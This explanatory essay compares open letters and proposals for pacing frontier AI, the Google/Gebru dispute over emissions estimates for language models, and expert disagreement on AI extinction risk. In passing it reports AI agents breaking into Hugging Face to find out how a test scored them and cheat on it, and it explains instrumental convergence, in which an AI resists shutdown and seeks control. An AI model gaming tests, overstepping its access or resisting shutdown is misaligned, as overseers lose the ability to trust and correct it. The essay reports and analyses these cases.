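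*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an open letter from employees of frontier AI labs. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of capabilities growing too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of setting the pace of AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

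These endorsements do not show that most staff agreed. Thezvi quotes a count, based on rough LinkedIn headcounts, in which the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The signatures were also not wholly independent of the company endorsements. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. But the signatories mostly stood to gain from rapid progress, so by Goldman's test of interests their worry deserves more weight than their reassurance would.

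In September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators whether or not other companies did. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised OpenAI would match that commitment.

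On 22 November, Pachocki published an essay proposing that developers commit to common limits on their models. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

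### How the requests differ

| | The 2023 letter | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Pachocki, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for slowing | The arrival of GPT-4 | A future need to buy time, chiefly if AI automates AI research | An agreed level of capability |
| Scope | Training of more powerful models, for at least six months | No slowdown yet, only the means to carry one out | Development beyond the limit, until developers reach a safety milestone |
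| Verification | Required, with no method given | One of the things to develop | Common measurements, including perplexity |
| Who decides | The labs, or governments if the labs fail to act | Governments, with the US supporting an international effort | Developers, by agreement |

The 2023 signatories wanted companies to stop first and work out the rules during the pause, whereas the staff who signed in 2026 wanted the means of slowing down to be ready first and did not commit to using it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed in 2026, wrote that it might never be needed. Others expected to need it soon. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". OpenAI's endorsement put the need for pacing "at some point in the future", which is close to the phrase the 2023 signatories had quoted back at the company.

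Some outsiders found the 2026 letter too mild. Nate Soares, who had signed the 2023 letter, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. He objected to the 2026 letter's opening statement that a better future "is not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, someone would close it immediately, and nobody would begin by praising its effect on commuting. thezvi agreed that the letter understated the danger but thought this was worth accepting to get the signatures. Vagueness, a flaw in the 2023 letter, was now a way to get people with different fears to sign the same request.

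Pachocki's proposal is the most technical of the three. A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Assuming natural logarithms, those are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear when the logarithm is between 0.68 and 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but says he does not know what they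 would be. He did not propose that range as the limit.

Exame points out two difficulties. Companies use different data, so their scores can't be compared without a common test. Later training can also make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured in pretraining, the first stage, so a company could respect the limit and still build a more capable model. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

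The computing threshold that the institute's staff suggested in 2023 has some of the same weakness, because later training can also add a lot of capability with little computation. But outsiders can partly track chips and data centres. Morgan Stanley's guess about GPT-5 shows how unreliable such tracking can be. Measuring perplexity requires access to the model itself, so a perplexity limit would depend on either trusting the companies or letting outside evaluators in.

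The parties also disagree about who should decide. The 2023 signatories wrote that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders", although they appealed to the labs first. In 2026 Wolfe wanted democratic processes to set the pace and thought this would require companies to tell the public more about their training. Pachocki's limits would start as an agreement between the developers, which leaves the decision with the people the signatories did not trust to make it alone.

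### Whether the outsiders were right early

The best evidence for the outsiders is what they said about competition, which they could understand without seeing any unreleased model. The institute's staff guessed in 2023 that the labs themselves would like a pause but felt pressure to keep training. In 2026 the employees wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but anyone who slows down alone loses ground.

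The 2023 letter also listed what governments should build, including a system of audits and a way to track large pools of computing power. In 2026 the employees wrote that the world still lacked the tools to set the pace of AI development. Companies and governments could have started on those tools in 2023 without a pause. Pichai said a pause would need governments, which was a reason to begin that work. Even Ng said he would welcome more safety research, transparency and auditing.

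But insiders may also have changed their minds because the evidence changed. In 2026 the employees' main worry was automated AI research, which the 2023 letter does not mention. In 2023 GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam. By June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, and Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models four years earlier could barely write a coherent line of code. A six-month pause starting in March 2023 would have ended that autumn, long before anyone had such systems to study. The institute's own staff expected the work on governance to take longer than six months.

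A commentator quoted by thezvi makes a stronger argument for waiting. He used to think a slowdown was pointless, and still believes that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, a much weaker 2019 model, would have changed nothing. But he says AI agents now greatly speed up the work of the best safety researchers he knows, so an extra six months might be decisive. If he is right, a month's pause would have helped much less in 2023 than in 2026.

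This argument may always favour waiting a little longer, even as pausing becomes more expensive. Axios estimated in July 2026 that about 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Waiting for evidence is also safe only if the first clear evidence is mild enough to survive, as it has been so far. The break-in at Hugging Face did real but limited harm, much like the harm LeCun had said should stop a deployment, and Altman said it made OpenAI pause its own training. Ng had said in 2023 that he saw no realistic risk of AI escape. He meant an AI that outwits all of humanity, so the incident does not refute him, but it is a reason to be less confident than he was.

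The outsiders were probably right that companies were racing with no way to slow down together, and insiders had good reason to act on that in 2023. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows whether stopping at GPT-4 would have made anyone safer, because nobody tried it. The insiders' worst mistake was letting their objections to the pause decide how they responded to the rest of the letter.

The 2023 and 2026 letters ask for different things and came out more than three years apart, so comparing them can't show how much the source of the criticism mattered. Insiders may have accepted from colleagues what they had rejected from outsiders, which would fit the intergroup sensitivity effect. One OpenAI employee who signed the 2026 letter called it the first of its kind that he found "meaningfully reasonable", because it asked the government for something the labs could not do alone. The 2023 signatories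 had also wanted governments to act, but only if the labs failed to.

### What companies and governments have done since

So far, companies have mostly acted alone. Besides pausing some training after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI decided in September not to release the successor to GPT-6 Astra after the new model did worse in safety tests, Exame reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. These decisions show that a company can hold back on its own for a time, but they did not bind OpenAI's competitors.

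In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together because coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on the industry to regulate itself. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Altman has since argued that a discussion of perplexity could further the accord's goals, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

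The Future of Life Institute has since asked for more than it did in 2023. The Center for AI Safety reported that the institute's 2025 letter, with over 50,000 signatories, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing it.

When Pachocki published his proposal in late November 2026, it had no figure for the first limit and no starting date, and no group of companies had agreed to it. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and The Straits Times expected the new Congress to take up AI rules that Trump opposed.

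## Google and the disputed cost of large language models, 2019–2021

Google had better information than outside researchers in a dispute over the carbon dioxide emissions from training language models, just as only OpenAI could say with authority in 2023 whether it was training GPT-5. Several Google employees repeated an estimate by university researchers in a paper criticising large language models, and the company told them to withdraw the paper. In 2021 Google engineers showed that the estimate was 88 times too high. Most of the paper's argument did not depend on that figure.

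### An estimate made from outside

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the emissions from training several language models. They worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and could not read the developers' electricity meters. Instead they ran models on their own chips for up to a day, recorded the power draw, and took the full training times from the developers' papers. Then they calculated

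energy in kWh = 1.58 × hours × watts / 1000

CO₂e in pounds = 0.954 × energy in kWh

The 1.58 allows for cooling and other overheads in an average data centre, and 0.954 is the average emissions rate for American electricity. CO₂e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect. By this method, training BERT, a widely used Google model, emitted 1,438 pounds of CO₂e, somewhat less than one passenger's share of a flight between New York and San Francisco.

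Strubell and colleagues' estimate for a *neural architecture search*, in which a program tries thousands of designs for a model and keeps the best, was far larger. Google researchers had run a search that found a design called the Evolved Transformer after 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues based their estimate on a large model of the standard design, the Transformer, which took 84 hours to complete 300,000 steps on eight Nvidia P100 chips. At that rate, the search would have taken those eight chips about 274,120 hours and emitted 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, fuel included.

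Google had used its own chips, called TPUs. Strubell and colleagues also listed the TPU hours but left the emissions blank because they could find no public information on how much power the chips drew.

### The paper Google wanted withdrawn

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, used the estimate in a paper they wrote with five others, four of them at Google. In the published version, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), they asked whether language models were becoming too big and argued that climate damage falls first on people who gain little from the models. Flooding threatens the Maldives and Sudan, for example, but nobody was building such large models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

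In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Bender and colleagues argued that a larger collection of text is not necessarily more varied. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men. The makers of another collection removed every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly about sex, a filter that would also remove much writing by LGBTQ people. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to gather only as much text as they could document. They also held that a language model strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning", like a parrot, and that readers mistake its fluency for thought. They cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

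Sánchez García and Gasser write in *Stochastic Parrots* that the paper was submitted to a conference in October 2020. Google then asked Gebru to withdraw it, which both sides confirm, according to Fortune (2020). The two sides disagree about much of the rest. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email that each side sent to colleagues.

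Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had shared the paper internally a day before the conference deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for their comments. He said the reviewers found that it "ignored too much relevant research" because it discussed the environmental impact of large models without considering later work showing much greater efficiency, and raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it.

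Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. For two months the policy staff only asked her for updates. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at about two hours' notice and told her to retract the paper within days. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who wrote them. She wrote a detailed response, and Google ignored it and repeated the order.

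The accounts are partly compatible. Gebru could have told the policy staff about the project months ahead and still have sent the finished paper for formal review a day before the deadline. Dean did not explain in his email why the authors could not discuss the objections with the people who made them.

How Gebru left Google is also disputed. Dean wrote that she had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone consulted in the review, and that the company accepted her resignation. According to her account in DatacenterDynamics, she said she would not retract the paper without further discussion, and would resign after an appropriate time if there was none. Google accepted immediately and cut off her access to its systems, which she considers a firing.

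VentureBeat reported that within days nearly 800 Google employees and more than 1,100 outside supporters had signed a letter demanding to know who had decided that the paper should be withdrawn. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with Gebru and had openly criticised the company's treatment of her. Google said that Mitchell had moved confidential documents out of the company.

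The paper appeared in March and listed four authors, one as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to its acknowledgements, seven people had written it, but some had to remove their names at their employer's request. Bender (2021) named all seven, including Mitchell, in slides for a later talk of the same title.

Dean faulted the paper for what it left out, so his objection was not a dismissal, but it did amount to saying that the authors lacked facts. His email named no studies, however. Missing references are usually a reason to revise a paper, and Gebru says she was already preparing to do so. It is hard to judge from the published version how well the objection fitted the draft, because the authors were still adding sources in January 2021. The published version does discuss ways to shrink models and calls for more efficient ones.

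Gebru was an insider, so the experiments on outside critics cannot fully explain her case. But she was about to criticise the company's technology in public, and Hornsey and colleagues had found that a member's criticism seems less appropriate when it is made publicly. Google may also have been protecting a product, since it was already using a large language model in its search engine.

### What Google's engineers corrected

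*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., April 2021) recalculated the emissions of the architecture search. Its co-authors included Dean and all the researchers who had run the search.

To save money, those researchers had tested candidate designs on a small version of the task and scaled up only the winners. Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size tests throughout. The search had in fact used a smaller model, which made each step 2.3 times cheaper. It had also processed 4,096 tokens per step instead of 32,768, which made each step another eight times cheaper. Google's data centre and chips were more efficient than the average ones in the estimate, too. Correcting for each of these in turn gives:

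| Correction | Factor | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (Strubell and colleagues) | | 284 t |
| Smaller model | 2.3 | 122 t |
| Less text per step | 8 | 15.2 t |
| More efficient data centre | 1.4 | 10.6 t |
| More efficient chips | 3.3 | 3.2 t |

The misunderstanding about the task accounts for a factor of 18.7, and secrecy did not cause it. Google's researchers had published the model's size and the amount of text per step, although Patterson and colleagues concede that these details were scattered over several subsections. The table that Strubell and colleagues published also contained a clue, because it equated 32,623 hours on one Google chip with 274,120 hours on eight P100s, as if Google's chip were 67 times as fast as a P100. Patterson and colleagues measured it at 4.3 times as fast on the large Transformer. Someone who knew the chips well might have noticed that the two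 rows could not describe the same work.

The remaining factor of nearly five comes from Strubell and colleagues' stated assumptions of ordinary chips and average American conditions, so it is not really a mistake. They could have looked up the overheads of Google's data centres, which the company publishes, but not the power draw of its chips. So "88 times too high" is correct as a comparison with what Google emitted, but 18.7 is the fairer measure of the outsiders' error.

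Strubell and colleagues had put the power draw of a P100 at 189 watts, but Google's measurement, reported by Patterson and colleagues, was 296 watts when training the large Transformer, partly because it included everything in the rack. The 15.2-ton estimate still uses the lower figure, so it may be too low for an average data centre.

Patterson and colleagues also complained that the popular press had reported the search's emissions as those of training a single model. A search is like designing a light bulb, which the manufacturer does once, not for every bulb. When Google used the Evolved Transformer design for a chatbot called Meena, it avoided 48.5 tons of emissions, about 15 times what the search had emitted. Bender and colleagues wrote that Strubell and colleagues had trained a model with architecture search and estimated its emissions, but Strubell and colleagues had never run the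 search.

### What the correction leaves standing

The 284-ton figure was wrong, and Bender and colleagues should not have used it as they did. The correction also weakens their assumption that larger models have a greater environmental impact. Google's GShard had 619 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. Yet training GShard used about a fiftieth of the energy, because only a small part of the model was active for any given token.

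Patterson and colleagues put the training of GPT-3 at 552 tons, almost twice the mistaken estimate for the search and about as much as three round trips between San Francisco and New York by a full-sized passenger jet. So by 2020 training one language model could emit hundreds of tons, though Google's own models in the comparison emitted about 4 to 96 tons each. Google could also fairly reply that training the four largest of these took less than 0.005% of the electricity it used in a year.

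Strubell and colleagues had calculated that the search cost up to about $147,000 in rented computing time, a figure Bender and colleagues repeated as $150,000. This claim also stands, because the calculation started from the correct number of hours on Google's chips and so was not affected by the confusion about the size of the task.

The rest of Bender and colleagues' paper does not depend on an emissions figure. Measuring a data centre's electricity use cannot show whether its models repeat the prejudices in their training text, whether developers know what that text contains, or whether a model understands anything. Some of those claims are contestable on other grounds, especially the one about understanding. Dean had also objected to the paper's treatment of bias, but Patterson and colleagues did not pursue that objection. Dean was one of their co-authors, and about four months after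 he defended the demand for the paper's withdrawal, they wrote that Bender and colleagues "raise several legitimate issues".

The correction came a month after the paper appeared. If Google's reviewers already knew in November 2020 that the 284 tons was wrong, they could have told Bender and colleagues, who could then have fixed it before publication. Neither Dean's email nor Gebru's mentions the architecture search. Bender and colleagues thanked Strubell for comments, and Patterson and colleagues thanked her for several suggestions, including adding data on the five large models.

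Patterson and colleagues reached a conclusion their critics could accept, that researchers should publish the energy use and emissions of large training runs. They also endorsed earlier requests by Strubell and colleagues that researchers report training times and give more attention to efficiency. A 2022 follow-up by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, reported that where papers left out emissions, estimates had been wrong by factors of 100 to 100,000. The developers who left out the numbers share the blame for those errors.

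### What a Gemini prompt uses

Training uses less energy than running finished models for users. Patterson and colleagues cited an Nvidia estimate that running models accounts for 80–90% of the work, and Bender and colleagues had also warned that it could use far more energy than training. For years outsiders had to guess how much energy a chatbot's answer took.

In August 2025 Google published its own measurements in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), with Dean and Patterson again among the authors. In May 2025 the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, used 0.24 watt-hours of energy, less than a television uses in nine seconds. It also produced 0.03 grams of CO₂e and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data*, called Google's figures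 the most transparent estimate yet from a big AI company.

In some respects Google counted more than outsiders had. The chips that run the model accounted for 0.14 watt-hours, and the rest went to supporting processors and memory, idle machines kept in reserve, and overheads such as cooling. A narrower method, closer to earlier benchmarks, would have given 0.10 watt-hours. But Elsworth and colleagues excluded training, the networks outside Google's control and the user's device.

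Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's environmental impact at the University of California, Riverside, accused Google of "hiding the critical information", according to PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information*. Neowin's *Experts accuse Google of downplaying AI water use* reports that he and another researcher, Alex de Vries-Gao, objected that Google had left out indirect water use, which is mainly the water that power stations consume to generate the electricity. Ren's earlier estimates of up to 50 millilitres per answer had included indirect use, so Google was comparing its five drops with a broader measure.

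They also objected to the median. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a few prompts use far more energy than the rest and would distort an average. The median is useful for describing a typical prompt, but not for estimating total energy use. If 90 of every 100 prompts used 0.24 watt-hours and the other ten used 10 each, the median would be 0.24 and the average about 1.2. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would then miss four-fifths of the energy.

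The emissions figure also depends on an accounting choice. Elsworth and colleagues credited Google for the clean energy it buys, which lowers the emissions from its electricity from 345 grams of CO₂e per kilowatt-hour, the average for the grids it draws on, to 94. Without that credit, a median prompt would account for about 0.09 grams, three times the published figure. Outsiders can calculate this because Google disclosed both numbers. Strubell and colleagues had no comparable data for Google's chips in 2019.

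These objections matter little for an individual user. Masley complained in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* that coverage of the critics would reinforce a false belief that chatbots add much to a person's water use. Even ten times Google's figure would be about half a teaspoon per prompt. But a town deciding whether to accept a data centre needs to know the total water use, which a median per prompt does not give.

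Later outside estimates of energy use have held up better than the one from 2019. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical ChatGPT prompt used about 0.3 watt-hours, and Sam Altman later gave an average of 0.34, without explaining what it included. De Vries-Gao's 2023 estimate of 3 watt-hours looks far too high beside Google's 0.24. But Elsworth and colleagues also reported that Google had cut the energy of its median prompt 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. De Vries-Gao's estimate and Google's figure describe different companies' models, so the comparison doesn't prove him right, but it suggests that an outside estimate can be far too high for 2025 and still have been reasonable when it was made.

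Ren also faulted Google for not disclosing how long the prompts were. Google could answer most of the remaining questions from records it already has. Elsworth and colleagues calculated energy per prompt by dividing the total energy each model used by the number of prompts it served, but published neither the totals nor the counts.

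## Meta's chief AI scientist, extinction warnings and surveys of experts

Nobody can measure the risk that a future AI system will wipe out humanity, and even the people who know the technology best disagree about it. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. By mid-2023, Hinton and Bengio were both warning about the technology. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a press event in Paris that the idea of a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023).

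### LeCun's arguments

LeCun accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought this was many years away. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, which he gave while at Meta, he said he was surprised by how well language models worked, but denied that making them bigger and training them on more data would produce human-level intelligence. He called language models an off-ramp on the highway towards intelligent machines. He therefore thought that current systems posed no existential risk, and that nobody yet had a good design for a system that might.

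TIME also reported that he expected language models to hit a dead end soon. He was wrong about the timing, judging by how much of Anthropic's code the company's own model was writing by 2026. His narrower claim about size and data is harder to test, because companies have also improved their models through later training.

LeCun also thought critics were asking for proof of safety too early. Nobody in 1930 could have said how to make a turbojet safe, he argued, because nobody had invented one, yet engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. They did not send an untested jet across the Atlantic with a thousand people aboard. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he said in Paris.

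TIME's editors added a note to the jet comparison saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made flying safe. The aviation industry survived those crashes and learned from them, but people who fear extinction doubt that humans would get a second attempt with a system much more capable than they are. LeCun also assumes that developers would stop, despite the competitive pressure that employees described in their 2026 letter.

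LeCun proposed a design in which engineers would hard-wire objectives into the system so that it could not produce any output that violated them while carrying out a task. He thought choosing these guardrails would be easier than people supposed, because it resembles writing laws for people. This is a concrete proposal that critics can dispute, for example by pointing out that people find loopholes in laws and that courts usually deal with them after someone has used them.

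His best-known argument is that fear of an AI takeover projects human nature onto machines. He saw no link between intelligence and the wish to dominate, which he thought evolved in social species with hierarchies, such as humans. Orangutans are clever but not social, he said, and have no desire to dominate anybody.

### What Hinton and Bengio replied

Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that he later put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. When TIME asked LeCun why Hinton disagreed with him, LeCun said that Hinton had a higher opinion of language models' intelligence than he did, and believed that a more intelligent entity would want to take over.

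At an MIT event in May 2023, Hinton said that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon discover that gaining more control helps with almost any goal. AI safety researchers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. For example, a system whose only goal is to cure a disease has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then find the cure, and more money and computing power would help it too. LeCun's point about orangutans doesn't answer this argument, because the argument doesn't depend on an urge to dominate. His hard-wired guardrails would answer it if they worked.

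The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small example of what Hinton described. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* reported in Czech that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how a test was scoring them and to cheat on it. They broke into a company without any apparent wish to rule anyone. The break-in was a long way from taking over the world, and it doesn't show that stronger systems would resist being switched off.

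Bengio disagreed mainly with LeCun's "you just don't build it". In an essay published in May 2023, he argued that even if someone learned to build a safe superintelligent system, somebody else might build a dangerous one through malice, carelessness or competitive pressure. LeCun was describing how a responsible engineer behaves. Knowing more about engineering doesn't settle Bengio's question of what happens if one developer is not responsible.

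### What LeCun said about the people who worry

In the TIME interview, LeCun said of people who call AI unsafe, "they are naive. They have no idea." He compared their movement to an apocalyptic cult and said that some of those who imagined criminals misusing open models were in the business of being paranoid. These insults alone would be dismissive, but he also explained why he thought these people were wrong, and readers can consider those arguments separately.

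LeCun could hardly say that Hinton and Bengio had no idea how AI works, so he said that they could not imagine how to make such systems safe, whereas he had thought about it for years. When two leading researchers cannot think of a safe design, they may lack imagination, or the problem may be very hard. LeCun had reason to be careful about dismissing them, because other researchers had mocked his ideas about neural networks for decades before those ideas worked. That record shows he can be right when most researchers disagree with him, but it was on a different question from AI safety.

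Hinton was a borderline case because he had worked at Google, and Bengio was an academic. LeCun had access to Meta's systems that neither of them had, but he didn't base his case on it. His arguments about jets and orangutans use only what an outsider could know. He did use inside knowledge to defend Meta's motives, but outsiders have no way to check his claim that those motives were not the ones they imagined.

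LeCun also conceded to TIME that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent". By 2026 he had left the company. Angelo (2026) reported in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* that LeCun told the public to listen to economists about forecasts of mass job losses, and not to chief executives, because they had "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". He mentioned extinction only to say that reading about it had made some high-school students depressed.

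Critics had long questioned Meta's motives in the same way, and anyone who thinks interests disqualify a speaker should apply that rule to chief scientists as well as chief executives. Alexander notes that LeCun now runs a $3 billion AI company. But a financial interest can bias someone in either direction, since an executive may exaggerate the danger of AI to make a product look powerful or play it down to avoid regulation. When speakers have a stake, that is a reason to look for people without one, and Alexander argues that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside.

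### Whether people who know AI worry less

If people feared extinction from AI because they didn't understand it, those who publish AI research should have little fear of it. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed these researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in Hungarian, describes the survey, for which AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at any of six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. They estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was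 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. But a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

Even if every researcher who did not reply was completely unworried, about 760 published AI researchers gave a chance of 10% or more, and they cannot all be dismissed as having no idea how AI works. The survey is much weaker evidence of what the typical researcher thinks, because worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

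It is also weak evidence about the risk itself, as two of the other answers show. Respondents thought there was an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the corresponding date was 2098. The definitions differ, but a gap of 56 years suggests that many respondents had not thought the questions through.

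Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, had already used AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 to answer criticism of their method. She said misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method was. That is a form of "you don't understand our work", but she accepted that her brief description of an earlier survey may have been partly to blame, and she went through the main concerns.

Some people outside the field worry more than researchers do, which gives LeCun's complaint some support. Taylor reported that 42% of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit in June 2023 said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. They ran companies such as Walmart and Coca-Cola, and probably few of them knew much about neural networks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject put the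 risk at about 50% before it began, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. But people who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most, and the organisers worded the question slightly differently from the one put to researchers.

The AI Impacts survey probably included too few staff from frontier labs, who know most about the strongest models, because their companies now publish less at the conferences it drew on. Some of these staff are worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

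Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. This may be because the lab researchers had seen evidence that the academics had not, or because people who already expect explosive growth are more likely to take a job at a frontier lab.

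A small poll from October 2026 shows that researchers can share LeCun's doubts about current methods and still worry about AI's risks. The website Cybernews asked 103 people who had worked on AI papers, and 52.4% said that general human-level AI would require a fundamental breakthrough, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported in Romanian. Yet 63.7% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Given the size of the two groups, at least 16 or so of the 103 must have held both views. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

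### The same charge against the sceptics

People who worry about AI also call their opponents uninformed. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorted sceptics into types, including "Non-Experts", "Wrong Experts" and "Ignorant of Literature". He thought many commentators had never read the main books on AI risk. He also argued that being an expert in building AI doesn't make someone an expert in its safety, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. LeCun's advice to ask economists about jobs follows the same principle.

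Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. He collected the insults that sceptics had used against people like him, such as "luddite", "alchemists" and "AI weenies". He preferred to compare sceptics to people who deny climate change, saying that they doubted a scientific consensus in the AI safety community. But people often join that community because they are already worried, so an outsider can learn little from their agreement. Climate scientists also have a century of temperature records. Yampolskiy partly accepted this, writing that the evidence about future superintelligent systems was weaker and that "skepticism" was a fairer word there than "denial".

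Like LeCun, he both labelled people and answered arguments. For example, he responded to the objection that dangerous AI is too far away to worry about by saying that making it safe might take even longer.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether sceptics know less about AI safety. He surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. He reports that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

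Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. He writes in his summary that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew the safety terms tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

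He concluded that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in opinion.

A few safety researchers could have produced even this much. The percentages that Field gives for occupations fit a total of 86 answers, eight of them from safety researchers. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave the statement that the risks are overstated an average of 1.57, against about 3.3 for everyone else, a difference of 1.45 standard deviations. Suppose that they also knew the term better by two standard deviations, which would be unsurprising in people who work on the subject. With 9.3% of the sample in one group and 90.7% in the other, the size of the resulting correlation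 is

0.093 × 0.907 × 1.45 × 2 ≈ 0.24

It would be negative and about as strong as the one Field found, even if knowing the term made no difference to anybody else.

People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of the sample did not know the term, but 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. And people may learn the vocabulary because they are already worried, rather than become worried by learning it. The most concerned participants, meanwhile, were slightly less familiar with technical machine learning terms, so each camp could find some support in the survey for calling the other ignorant.

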